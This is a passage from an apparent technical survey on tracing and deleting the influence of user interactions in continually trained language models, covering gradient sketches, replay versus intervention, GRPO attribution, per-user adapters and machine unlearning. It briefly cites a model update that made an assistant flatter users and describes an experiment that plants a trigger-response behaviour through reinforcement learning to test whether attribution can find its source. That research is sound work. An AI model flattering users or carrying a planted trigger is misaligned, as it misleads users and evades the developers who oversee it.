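(ε² − ε³) · k ≥ 12 ln n

For 100,000 examples and 4,096 values, the right side is about 138, so ε² − ε³ must be at least 0.034. This gives an ε of about 0.21. Nautival describes this as 21% distortion, but it is an absolute error, not a percentage of each score. If two interactions have true products of 0.05 and 0.30 with a query, the products estimated from their sketches could be 0.26 and 0.09, reversing their order.

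For 100,000 examples and 512 values, the bound requires ε² − ε³ to be at least 0.27. That expression never exceeds 4/27, or about 0.148, for errors between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With that many examples, it needs at least 933 values to give any guarantee. Even for one user's 500 interactions, 512 values would guarantee only that the error stays below about 0.62.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst error among billions of pairs. A typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.04 with 512 values and 0.016 with 4,096. An error of 0.04 hardly matters for an interaction with a product of 0.5, but it could easily reorder thousands of interactions whose products are all near zero.

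*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of the space by storing each layer's compressed table as one column and one row whose product approximates it. A 64-by-64 table then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. In its experiments, a larger table stored approximately gave better scores than a smaller one stored precisely. Storing less also speeds up queries, since reading gradients from disk took about 96% of LoGra's query time. In one test with 233,000 training examples, total query time fell from 211 seconds to 7. The largest store covered 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion weights.

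In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) keep only the sign of each compressed number, plus one scale per layer. A 2 KB record can then hold about 16,000 signs instead of 512 full numbers. The query stays at full precision. On models with up to 32 billion weights, records of less than 16 KB were competitive with other methods' records over 100 times as large. By comparison, the full gradient of a model with 8 billion weights would take 16 GB per example. However, the method chooses which directions to keep from the finished model's training gradients, so it needs more than Traceprop's single pass.

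### What to decide before training

Gradient sketches are useful because developers can choose their questions after training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids storing sketches but requires the developer to choose validation examples before training. At every step, the software multiplies each training example's gradient by the validation gradient and the learning rate, then adds the result to that example's running score. It can do this without building a separate gradient for each example, so training runs at nearly normal speed. A more precise version, which also accounts for interactions among the examples in a mini-batch, takes about twice as long.

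The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding an example over all the groups it could join. In the earlier two-step run, the trained weight was 0.2a + 0.4b − 0.08ab. Ordinary Shapley values split the joint term equally, giving 0.16 to a and 0.36 to b. The in-run version is calculated separately for each step. With one interaction per step, it would give 0.2 to a and 0.32 to b, which are their contributions. The value for a is larger than its leave-one-out effect of 0.12. Both pairs of values add up to 0.52.

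*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that its method is limited in some real-time learning systems because it needs validation data in advance. For example, OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, so it would probably have had no validation examples for it either. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during training and using them to approximate the scores for later questions. Their fast calculations also assume plain gradient descent, which they use as an approximation when the real optimizer is Adam.

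With dattri-LLM, a developer can capture gradients from an existing training program, including one for reinforcement learning, by wrapping a single command. The library files each gradient under a hash of the example's input, so the example's position in a shuffled dataset doesn't matter. This fits well with a log that already has a hash for each interaction. But if two users submit identical text, the hashes will match, so the log still needs separate identifiers.

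The developer also has to choose what to capture. AdamW-aware attribution needs the optimizer's running averages from the step when the model used the example. Those averages change at every step, and a random projection mixes the weights together, so nobody can apply the averages to a sketch afterward. A developer who stored only ordinary sketches can compare gradients later, but can't switch to the more faithful method without a replay.

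*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that supports several of these trade-offs. The library can save gradients for later questions, which adds an estimated 17% to running time if it collects them during training. It can also go through the training data after the questions are known and save only the scores, which avoids compression but requires another pass for each new set of questions. Its version of MAGIC can also be used for later questions, but only if the developer trained the model with Bergson's software.

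Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 by retraining it 400 times. MAGIC, which works back through the entire training run, had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.983. The LDS was 0.387 for SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints; 0.257 for EK-FAC, which uses only the final checkpoint; and 0.184 for TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients from that checkpoint. MAGIC also gave useful results for an adapter on a model with 7 billion weights. Removing the 10% of training tokens with the highest MAGIC scores raised the loss on a biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

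A developer can query Bergson without having a correct answer to compare with. To trace flattery, for example, a developer could generate several responses to the same prompt and have another model score how flattering each one is. Bergson uses a formula from reinforcement learning to turn those scores into a loss, then looks for training examples with matching gradients. OpenAI could have run such a query after users complained, if it had the gradients or could recompute them.

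| Tool | What the developer must settle before training | What anyone can ask afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | Which adapter layers to record and how large the sketches are | Any question that can be written as a loss |
| In-Run Data Shapley | The validation examples | How much each interaction contributed on those examples; other questions need saved checkpoints |
| dattri-LLM, saving gradients | Which layers to record, and whether to include the optimizer's state | Any such question, by any method that the saved data can support |
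| Bergson, saving gradients | Whether to collect them during training or in a later pass | Any such question |
| Bergson, saving only scores | Nothing, if the model and data remain available | Only the questions chosen for that pass |
| Bergson's MAGIC | To train with Bergson's software | Any such question, with a new backward run for each |

The right choice also depends on the size of the update. For one user's 500 interactions, full adapter gradients would take only 4.2 GB, so there is little reason to accept the errors of a 2 KB sketch. If the update is as short as the 31-step stages in Paula and colleagues' experiment, the developer could replay it without the few suspect interactions and measure their effect directly. Such replays are impractical for a shared model trained on a million interactions per cycle, but a sketch can at least narrow down which interactions to test.

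## When one interaction changes which interactions come next

A replay that leaves out one interaction keeps every later interaction as the log recorded it. But when a model learns from its users, those later interactions might have been different without the omitted one. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to stop using an outdated library, and the next update teaches it to stop. The user has no reason to complain again, so the log contains only one complaint. Without that update, the user would probably have complained again the next day, and the assistant would have learned the same lesson slightly later. A replay without the first complaint has no second one to learn from, which makes the first seem necessary for learning the lesson.

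Provenance also assumes that removing one interaction leaves the others unchanged. In the polynomial for the earlier two-step run, setting a to 0 leaves the weight that b alone would produce. But if b was a user's reaction to what the model had learned from a, then without a, b would have been different or would not have happened, and the polynomial has no token for that. Influence functions and trajectory attribution also hold the rest of the data fixed.

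### Replay and intervention

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions that have the same answer when the dataset is fixed. Both start by cancelling what the model learned from one interaction. The conversation still took place, but the model didn't update on it. They differ in what happens next:

- **Replay** trains the altered model on the recorded future.
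- **Intervention** lets the altered model carry on from that point and collect new interactions. Many futures are possible, so the effect is a difference between two averages, one with the update and one without.

When the model can't affect which data comes next, the intervention effect is simply the replay effect averaged over the possible futures. When it can, there is a second part:

intervention effect = average replay effect + effect of the changed future

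Rege derives this split for a tiny change in the weight given to an interaction. A similar split works for removing the update entirely.

### A two-round example

Rege's test case is a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, which could be two styles of answer. Let p be the probability of choosing option 1, and let the log-odds be ln(p/(1 − p)). After a reward R, the learner changes its log-odds as follows, where η is the step size:

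- If it chose option 1, it adds ηR/p.
- If it chose option 2, it subtracts ηR/(1 − p).

Dividing by the probability means that an unlikely choice moves the learner further than a likely one.

Suppose both options always pay 1, p starts at 0.5 and η is 1. In round one the learner picks option 1. Its log-odds rise from 0 to 2, which puts p at 0.881. Round two can then go two ways:

| Round-two choice | Chance, with first update | Final p, with first update | Chance, without it | Final p, without it | Replay effect |
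|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.8808 | 0.9583 | 0.5 | 0.8808 | +0.0775 |
| Option 2 | 0.1192 | 0.0017 | 0.5 | 0.1192 | −0.1175 |

If the log shows option 2 in round two, a replay indicates that the first interaction lowered the final probability of option 1 by 0.118, even though that interaction rewarded option 1. This happened because the first update made option 2 unlikely, so choosing option 2 anyway moved the log-odds by 8.4 instead of 2.

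We calculate the intervention effect by averaging over both choices. With the first update, the expected final probability of option 1 is 0.8808 × 0.9583 + 0.1192 × 0.0017 = 0.844. Without the update, it is 0.5. The first interaction therefore raised the expected probability by 0.344.

The average replay effect accounts for only 0.054 of that. The other 0.290 arises because the first update changes which option the learner is likely to see in round two. The update raises the probability of option 1 in that round by 0.381, and for a learner without that update, seeing option 1 instead of option 2 raises the final probability by 0.762. The product of these two increases is 0.290.

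Rege proved that the replay effect, even when averaged over possible logs, can be negative while the intervention effect is positive. By Rege's formulas, this happens if p starts at 0.25, both options always give a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.275 in round one and 2 in round two. Per unit of extra weight on the first interaction, the average replay effect is then −0.019 and the intervention effect is +0.245.

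The two effects converge when the steps are small. Here is the first example again with smaller steps:

| Step size | Intervention effect | Average replay | Changed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.054 | 0.290 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00500 | 0.00495 | 0.00005 |

Rege proved that for this kind of learner the gap shrinks with the square of the step size, as long as neither option becomes too unlikely. Fine-tuning's small steps help, but it takes many of them. With a constant step size, Rege's upper bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of rounds still to come.

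### Why replays can't supply the missing part

In general, a developer can't work out the intervention effect from replays, however many they run. This is true even in the best possible case, which Rege considers, where the developer knows how likely every possible future was and can replay the altered learner through each one.

The proof uses a family of worlds that look identical in every replay. The learner's state is a single number, which is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if we cancel that update. The second interaction is either 1 or 0, and the final result equals it. The chance of a 1 is σ(γ × state), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and γ describes how the world responds to the learner.

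In the recorded run, the state is 0 when the second interaction arrives, so the chance of a 1 is one half whatever γ is. Every replay ends at whatever the second interaction was, so the replays don't depend on γ either. But cancelling the first update lowers the expected result from 0.5 to 0.119 if γ is 2, and raises it to 0.881 if γ is −2. We can't tell which is true from the log or the replays, because the learner was always in state 0 when the second interaction arrived.

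### When output probabilities are enough

The developer can recover the intervention effect if the model's weights influence users' later prompts and feedback only through the model's outputs. Those prompts and feedback may depend on anything already in the log, including earlier responses. The developer must also know the update rule and the probability of each output, and be able to evaluate the final model.

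There also has to be enough overlap, meaning that the recorded model could have produced any future that the altered model could. To weight each recorded future, we divide the altered model's probability of producing each later output in the log by the recorded model's probability, then multiply these ratios. The probabilities of the prompts and feedback cancel out, so we don't need to know how users decide what to write.

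In the two-round example, a log with option 1 in round two gets a weight of 0.5/0.881 = 0.568, and a log with option 2 gets 0.5/0.119 = 4.19. The expected final probability without the first update is

0.881 × 0.568 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 4.19 × 0.119 = 0.5

which matches the direct calculation, although every log in it came from a learner that had made the first update.

A training log should therefore include the probability of each output when the model served it. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, and the log can store its logarithm as one number. At 8 bytes each, a million responses need 8 MB. The number should reflect the sampling settings as well as the checkpoint. A developer who kept the checkpoint, the full prompt and the settings could recompute the probability later, apart from rounding differences, but recording it at the time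 is easier.

Overlap can fail in ordinary products. If the software always picks the most likely token, the recorded model could not have produced anything else, so its logs can't represent an altered model that would have answered differently. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

Even with overlap, the weights become unmanageable for long outputs. If an altered model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability 1% higher, the ratio is about 145 for that response and about 21,000 for two such responses. A few logs with huge weights would dominate any average. Rege's result also concerns the probabilities of all possible futures, while a developer usually has a log of only one. Each estimate would still require a replay to find the altered model's parameters at every later step.

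### Users who adapt to the model

People change what they ask for as they learn what a model can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture using an image generator, without being told which of three versions they had. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the original than those with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

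*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how this could reverse a comparison. An old model and a new one both write usable routine emails 90% of the time. For difficult emails, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, which encourages people to try difficult ones. Over two rounds, its overall success rate is 81%, against 87% for the old model. On a fixed set of prompts that included difficult emails, the new model would have the higher success rate.

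This kind of adaptation doesn't violate Rege's condition, because users react to responses in the log. The same history would lead to the same reaction whichever model produced it. The participants in the image experiment adapted by trial and error, so a complete record of their prompts and images would contain what they reacted to.

The condition fails when the model influences users through something the log doesn't record. Someone may try a difficult request because a colleague got a good answer, or stop using the product because of a news story about the model's flattery. A single-user log would miss the colleague's conversation, and no product's log includes the news story. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a lab experiment that participants' behavior differed significantly depending on what they were told about how a recommendation algorithm worked. If an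 altered model would have led to a different announcement or reputation, output probabilities can't account for that difference.

The developer's decisions can also break the condition. Cursor deploys a new checkpoint only if its tests go well, so an altered checkpoint might never have reached users. The calculation could include a fixed rule for passing the tests, but a manager's judgment is much harder to reconstruct.

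An A/B test avoids most of these difficulties because each version collects its own interactions from real users. Li shows that such tests capture the effect of users adapting to each model, which replaying the same prompts through both models leaves out. A developer could train one version with a source of feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and another without it, then give the two versions to different users. The effect of a single interaction would usually be far too small to detect this way.

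### Looking only a few rounds ahead

A compromise between replay and intervention follows the changed future for a limited number of rounds. In Rege's version, for the next L rounds, the altered learner influences which data arrives. After that, data arrives with the same probabilities as for the recorded learner, and the altered learner keeps training on it. Setting L = 0 gives the average replay effect, and setting L to the number of remaining rounds gives the full intervention effect.

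For an interaction at round t of T, the error from stopping after L rounds is at most

B × Σ κₛ Δₛ ρₜ₊₁ … ρₛ₋₁, summed over rounds s = t + L + 1 to T

The four quantities are upper limits:

- B limits how far the interaction's own update shifts the learner, per unit of weight.
- ρ limits how much each later update can multiply that shift.
- κ limits how strongly a shift in the learner changes the data that arrives in round s.
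- Δ limits how much the expected final result depends on what happens in round s.

Suppose B × κ × Δ is 0.01 in every round. If ρ is 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 with no window, and a window of 22 rounds lowers that bound to below 0.01. If ρ is 1, every omitted round adds 0.01 to the bound, so with 100 rounds to go, the error could still reach 0.78 with the same window. If ρ is above 1, later rounds add even more, so a short window gives only a weak bound.

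Using this bound on a deployed model would require a value for κ. A developer can calculate κ from the model when the learner acts only through its outputs, but if users respond by other routes, κ depends on the same unknown reactions that replays can't reveal.

### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

In online RL, a model alternates between producing responses and training on them, so each update changes the next round's data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of attribution in this setting. It uses PPO, a common RL method that limits how much the model changes in each round.

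They avoided the problem of earlier interactions changing later ones by attributing only within a round, because a round's data stays fixed from collection until the round ends. They used a version of TracIn to score each record's influence on a target, such as the probability of a certain action or an estimate of future reward. The most harmful records tended to have wrong estimates of how much better or worse an action was than average, so training reinforced poor actions or discouraged good ones.

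Filtering out harmful records before each update cut the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20% to 67% across several simulated tasks. When the researchers trained a language model to be less toxic, filtering removed about half the data and cut the total running time by about three quarters. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) extends this kind of filtering to PPO training of reasoning language models, which can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The scores are therefore useful for choosing data, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear interpretation in terms of what would have happened without a record.

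Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effect across rounds. They divide it into an optimization effect, which passes through later updates on the recorded data, and a sampling effect, which passes through changes in the data itself. The sampling effect corresponds to Rege's changed future. They tested their estimates on two simulated robots with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), letting each retrained model collect new data:

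| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Optimization and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Filtering by the optimization effect alone reduced the number of responses or actions the models had to generate by an average of 42.8%.

This is encouraging for replay, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changed data had little time to build up. The test also used a simulated robot, whose surroundings don't form opinions about it as users do. With scores around 0.2, both estimates miss most of what determines the retraining results. Liu and colleagues proved that the sampling effect stays relatively small over many rounds under certain conditions, including a learning rate that keeps falling. A product that must keep adapting to its users may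 not meet that condition. They leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Many developers train language models with GRPO, an RL method that scores several responses to the same prompt relative to one another. To compute a response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage then multiplies the response's gradient.

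When every response is simply right or wrong, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a right response is the square root of the number of wrong ones divided by the number of right ones. Take a group of four:

| Right | Wrong | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
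| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

If one wrong response becomes right, the advantages of the other three change too, even though their text and rewards stay the same. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), however extreme a reward is. This limits the weight that a wildly wrong reward can give its own response, but the reward can still distort the weight of every other response in the group.

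Removing a response has similar effects. In a group with one right response and three wrong ones, removing the right one leaves three identical rewards, so all the advantages become zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A log would correctly list all four responses as used, but the three wrong ones influenced the model only because the right one was in the group.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make the dependence explicit. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, they show that a group's gradient is an average over pairs of responses. Each pair contributes

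½ × (difference between the two responses' gradients) × (difference between their rewards)

The gradients here are of each response's log-probability. Every contribution carries the product of two provenance tokens, and no response has a term of its own. A useful record must therefore keep the whole group with its rewards, including responses that no user saw.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the cause of a behavior under GRPO. Nautiyal trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced the link, and then some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the responses that earned the bonus and retraining reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while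 removing random responses had no effect.

The attribution methods picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but mostly by finding the steps in which the model was learning anything at all. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, did as well or better in two of three runs. The bonus created differences in reward within groups, and under GRPO only groups with such differences produce a gradient.

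Picking out individual responses was less reliable. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a response with the planted behavior above one without it from the same group, after adjusting for the responses' fluency. The three runs scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, where 0.5 is guessing. When the model from the second run generated new responses, the score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from guessing.

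These tests used newly generated responses because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals, which can't be used to compute gradients.

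## Keeping each user's influence separate, and deleting it

Tracing is hard when an update has mixed many people's interactions. A developer can avoid much of the problem by arranging training so that each user's interactions affect only certain weights. Deletion is then a demanding test of the trace, because if the trace is right, removing an interaction from everything it reached should produce the same model as training without it.

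### One adapter per user

Tan and colleagues call their version of this arrangement One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Each private adapter's lineage is one user's history, and the average history ranged from 56 to 960 items across seven tasks. A developer can therefore quickly retrain an adapter without a suspect item.

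In movie tagging, private adapters raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. On a citation prediction task, the researchers tried keeping only the 100 items in each user's history that least resembled the current question. Accuracy stayed at 68.3% with private adapters, but fell from 65.9% to 62.6% with a system that retrieved past items and added them to the prompt. An adapter can evidently learn from items that look unrelated to the question, so searching a history for similar text may miss the source of an answer.

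### Splitting the data behind a shared model

A developer who wants one system for everyone can still limit where each interaction goes. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards.
2. Train a different model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
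4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

To delete an interaction, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before its slice and retrains only the model for the shard that contained it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from pretrained models reduced the accuracy drop to about two points.

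SISA saves less time as deletion requests accumulate. One deletion affects one shard out of 20, but 20 random deletions affect about 13 shards and 60 affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. SISA also keeps each shard's weights separate but not its influence on answers, since every shard's model votes on every prediction.

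*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to LoRA so that a deletion needs no immediate retraining. The first slice of data trains an adapter in the model's last layer. The first and second slices then train an adapter in the layer before it, while the first adapter stays frozen, and so on. If someone deletes an interaction from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two can stay on because they weren't trained on slice 3.

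A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the method trains several copies with the slices in different orders. In a copy trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, the same deletion disables only the last adapter. The method removes the interaction's influence completely, but the disabled adapters were also trained on data that nobody asked to delete. The result therefore differs from a model retrained on all the remaining data.

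### Adapters generated from a running state

WASP, the hypernetwork system from Xie and colleagues, keeps a compact state for each user, made of a fixed number of numerical vectors. New interactions arrive in chunks of up to eight items. Before reading a chunk, WASP blends the user's previous state with a default state:

starting state = (1 − Λ) × default state + Λ × previous state

A learned gate, Λ, controls how much of the past to keep. The hypernetwork then updates the state using the new chunk and turns the updated state into an adapter. The state takes up 8.7 MB regardless of the history's length.

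The influence of old interactions fades but doesn't disappear. If Λ were 0.8 everywhere and nothing else changed the state, about 11% of an old state would remain after ten updates. In practice, the hypernetwork's revisions also depend on the old state, so no fixed share of the new state belongs to any one interaction. Nobody can therefore list what the state contains or subtract one interaction from it.

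In the researchers' tests on fixed histories, WASP's average classification accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.8% for OPPU. On a stream of product reviews, WASP scored 0.336 for word overlap with what users actually wrote. OPPU scored 0.326, even though the researchers retrained its adapters on the full history at every update. Once a history reached 20,000 tokens, an OPPU update took more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update.

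In a partly synthetic test, users reversed some of their opinions about film genres. WASP followed every reversal and still answered correctly 99.7% of the time about genres the update didn't mention. But reversing an opinion doesn't delete the original, because the new state still comes from a history that includes it.

Deletion is easy if the device still has the raw history. It could rebuild the state from the remaining chunks, because the hypernetwork's weights don't change during personalization. Test users in the review task averaged 5.8 updates at 113 milliseconds each on a data-center processor, or about 0.7 seconds in total. But WASP doesn't need the old history to keep working, and a device that has discarded it can only start again from the default state.

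WASP can also wait to update until the new interactions differ enough from what the current adapter predicts. A trace would then need to record which chunks shared an update. Removing one interaction could change when later updates happen, so rebuilding the state on the recorded schedule might not produce the state WASP would have reached without that interaction.

### How much of a private adapter is personal

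The private adapter described earlier takes up 8.4 MB. For a million users, storage looks like this:

| Stored for each user | Size per user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Latest adapter | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Optimizer's running averages, at 32 bits | 33.6 MB | 33.6 TB |
| Thirty daily copies of the adapter | 252 MB | 252 TB |
| Separate copy of a model with 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 14,000 TB |

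In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this storage is repetition. They treated each adapter as a change to the model's weight matrices and looked for directions of change that many users shared. Of 4,096 directions, 32 learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of other users' changes, measured as a sum of squares. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

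The researchers then shuffled the same training examples among made-up users and trained new adapters. Directions from those adapters accounted for 38% to 54% of real users' changes. Because shuffling had separated each real person's examples, this suggests that much of the overlap comes from the tasks. Directions learned from real users accounted for another 14 to 21 percentage points, so some of the overlap also reflects how the examples in a person's history are related.

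Two people's adapters can be similar without any data leaking between them. If both separately ask for shorter answers, their adapters may change in the same way, but each still derives from only one person's history. Storing the same change a million times is wasteful, so Sui and colleagues built LINEUP, which learns a shared bank of 32 small adapters and combines four of them for each request. The part fitted to each user is only eight numbers, or 16 bytes.

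At 1,024 users, LINEUP would need about 151 MB in total, compared with 8.6 GB for OPPU. At a million users, by the same accounting, the totals would be about 167 MB and 8.4 TB. LINEUP also scored better than OPPU on all six tasks, with 64.5% accuracy in movie tagging against OPPU's 61.9%. However, its trace is less useful, because although a user can delete their eight numbers, most of the personalization comes from a bank trained on other people's data.

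### Where other people's data gets in

None of these designs isolates users completely. OPPU starts from a model that already has a task adapter merged into it, trained on other users' data. Those users did not receive private adapters in the experiments, but in a product the same person could easily be in both groups. Deleting their private adapter would then leave their data's influence in the base model.

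WASP also has a task adapter, but its hypernetwork spreads more of each user's influence to other users. The hypernetwork has 836 million weights, and the version for continuing streams was trained on data from about 77,000 users. Exactly deleting a single interaction from one of those users would require retraining the hypernetwork and then regenerating the state and adapter of every user it serves.

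Other systems reuse adapters directly. Sui and colleagues describe Per-Pcs, which assembles pieces of different users' adapters, and MTA, which merges adapters from selected users before training further on the new user's data. Suppose a new user's starting adapter is a mixture of 60% Ana's adapter and 40% Ben's. If Ben deletes a conversation, the developer can retrain his adapter and recalculate the mixture. The developer also has to repeat any training done after the merge, because it started from weights that Ben had influenced.

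A user's private adapter can still depend on other users' feedback. This happens when a reward model trained on everyone's ratings scores responses during the adapter's training. The adapter's trace must therefore include the reward model's version and training data, as well as the user's own conversations.

### Exact and certified deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues define deletion as exact if training on a record and then deleting it gives the same probability distribution over models as never training on it. They compare distributions because training involves random choices. *Position* (2026) also uses retraining without the deleted data as the baseline, and argues that merely changing a model's outputs isn't machine unlearning. A model trained not to repeat someone's address may still have it in its weights.

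Some simple models allow exact deletion by subtraction. Schelter (2020), in *Amnesia*, calls this a decremental update. One of Schelter's examples is a recommender that counts how many people interacted with each item and with each pair of items. Suppose 20 people watched film A, 15 watched film B and 10 watched both. The similarity of the films is the number who watched both divided by the number who watched either:

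10 / (20 + 15 − 10) = 0.4

If someone who watched both deletes their history, each count falls by one and the similarity becomes 9/24, or 0.375. Retraining without that person's data would give the same result. Setting a provenance token to zero corrects a database count in the same way. On three datasets, these updates were between 100 and 100,000 times faster than retraining the recommender. They don't work for gradient descent, because each step depends on the ones before it.

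Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small, measured difference from retraining. For any set of possible models, let P be the probability that deletion produces a model in the set, and Q the probability that retraining does. Certified deletion requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P/Q ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, deletion is exact. If ε is 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. A looser version allows a small extra difference, δ.

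Even if deletion brings the weights close to those of a model retrained without the record, the small difference can still reveal that the record was there. For example, if only that record could have moved a certain weight away from zero, a leftover value of 0.001 would give it away. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise to the loss during the original training, which hides whatever the deletion misses.

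For linear models, their method corrects the weights in one step:

new weight = old weight + (deleted record's gradient) / (curvature from the remaining records)

The one-weight model trained on a and b settled at 1.2, where the gradient of a is −0.8 and the gradient of b is 0.8. The curvature of a is 1 and that of b is 4. Deleting a therefore moves the weight to 1.2 − 0.8/4 = 1, and deleting b moves it to 1.2 + 0.8/1 = 2. Both results match retraining, unlike the influence formula's estimates.

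The correction is exact for squared-error losses like this one. For logistic regression it leaves a small error, and the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions. A developer who keeps deleting must therefore eventually retrain or accept a weaker guarantee. Like influence functions, the method assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it doesn't suit fine-tuning a whole language model.

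Guo and colleagues count differential privacy as one way to meet their standard for deletion. Differentially private training limits how much any single record can change the distribution of models, so a deletion could meet the standard without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the record still contributes something, while forgetting requires that it contribute nothing. Guo's standard is reasonable for someone who wants to keep their participation secret, but it is too easy as a test of a trace, because a deletion that changes nothing can't show whether the trace was right.

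### Why a list of affected checkpoints doesn't avoid retraining

A developer can use a log to find every checkpoint saved after an interaction, and to restart training from the last one saved before it. But the log doesn't contain the weights that the later steps would have produced without the interaction.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested exact deletion by replay on language models. The original run recorded the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rates. The replay kept all of these but gave each deleted example a weight of zero and skipped any optimizer step with no data left. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, deleting a random 5% of the examples gave exactly the same parameters and optimizer state as a separate training run with the same changes.

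The trace needed for this was 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint. The replay took almost as long as the original training (3,136 seconds versus 3,183) because a deleted example had appeared near the start.

Deleting scattered examples usually means replaying most of the training run. If m deleted examples fall at random points in a single pass over the data, a developer must replay about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first of them. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. When Abdullah X instead deleted 1% of the data from late in a smaller model's run, the replay covered only 41% of the steps.

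Deleting a month-old interaction by replay from a shared model like Composer would mean rerunning the 144 later cycles built on it, so replay is practical mainly for private adapters with short updates.

The developer must also say which retraining the deletion should match. Abdullah X got different final weights when packing the remaining examples into new mini-batches than when leaving gaps where the deleted examples had been. Both runs excluded the deleted examples, so each produced a legitimate model trained without them.

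Many faster methods skip the replay and push the finished model away from the deleted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that methods using only the deleted data's gradients can't always match retraining, because the right correction depends on the order of the earlier training. For example, the one-weight model ends at 0.52 if it trains on a and then b, and at 0.56 in the other order. Without a, it would end at 0.4. Reversing one step on a, using its gradient at the final weight, overcorrects to 0.372 in the first case and undercorrects to 0.416 in the second.

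In that paper's experiments, models that went through the same training stages in different orders lost different amounts of mathematical ability after deletion, with gaps of more than 20%. The proof doesn't apply to a method that uses a trace of the training order.

For adapters, *U-CAN* (2026) aims only for a recommender whose suggestions are close to those of an adapter retrained on the remaining data. This is a practical goal for a product, but two adapters with different weights can make similar suggestions, so meeting it would be weak evidence that a trace was complete.

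Asking the model about the deleted data isn't a reliable test either. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the "deletion floor" as the average loss that retrained models would have on the deleted record. The floor can be low, for example when another user submitted the same correction.

An exact replay can also match its comparison run when the trace is wrong, because if the log omits one use of an interaction, both runs may still include that use. The comparison run has to start from an independent search for the user's data, including in the base model, the reward model and any merged adapters.

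### Erasing personal data without erasing the trace

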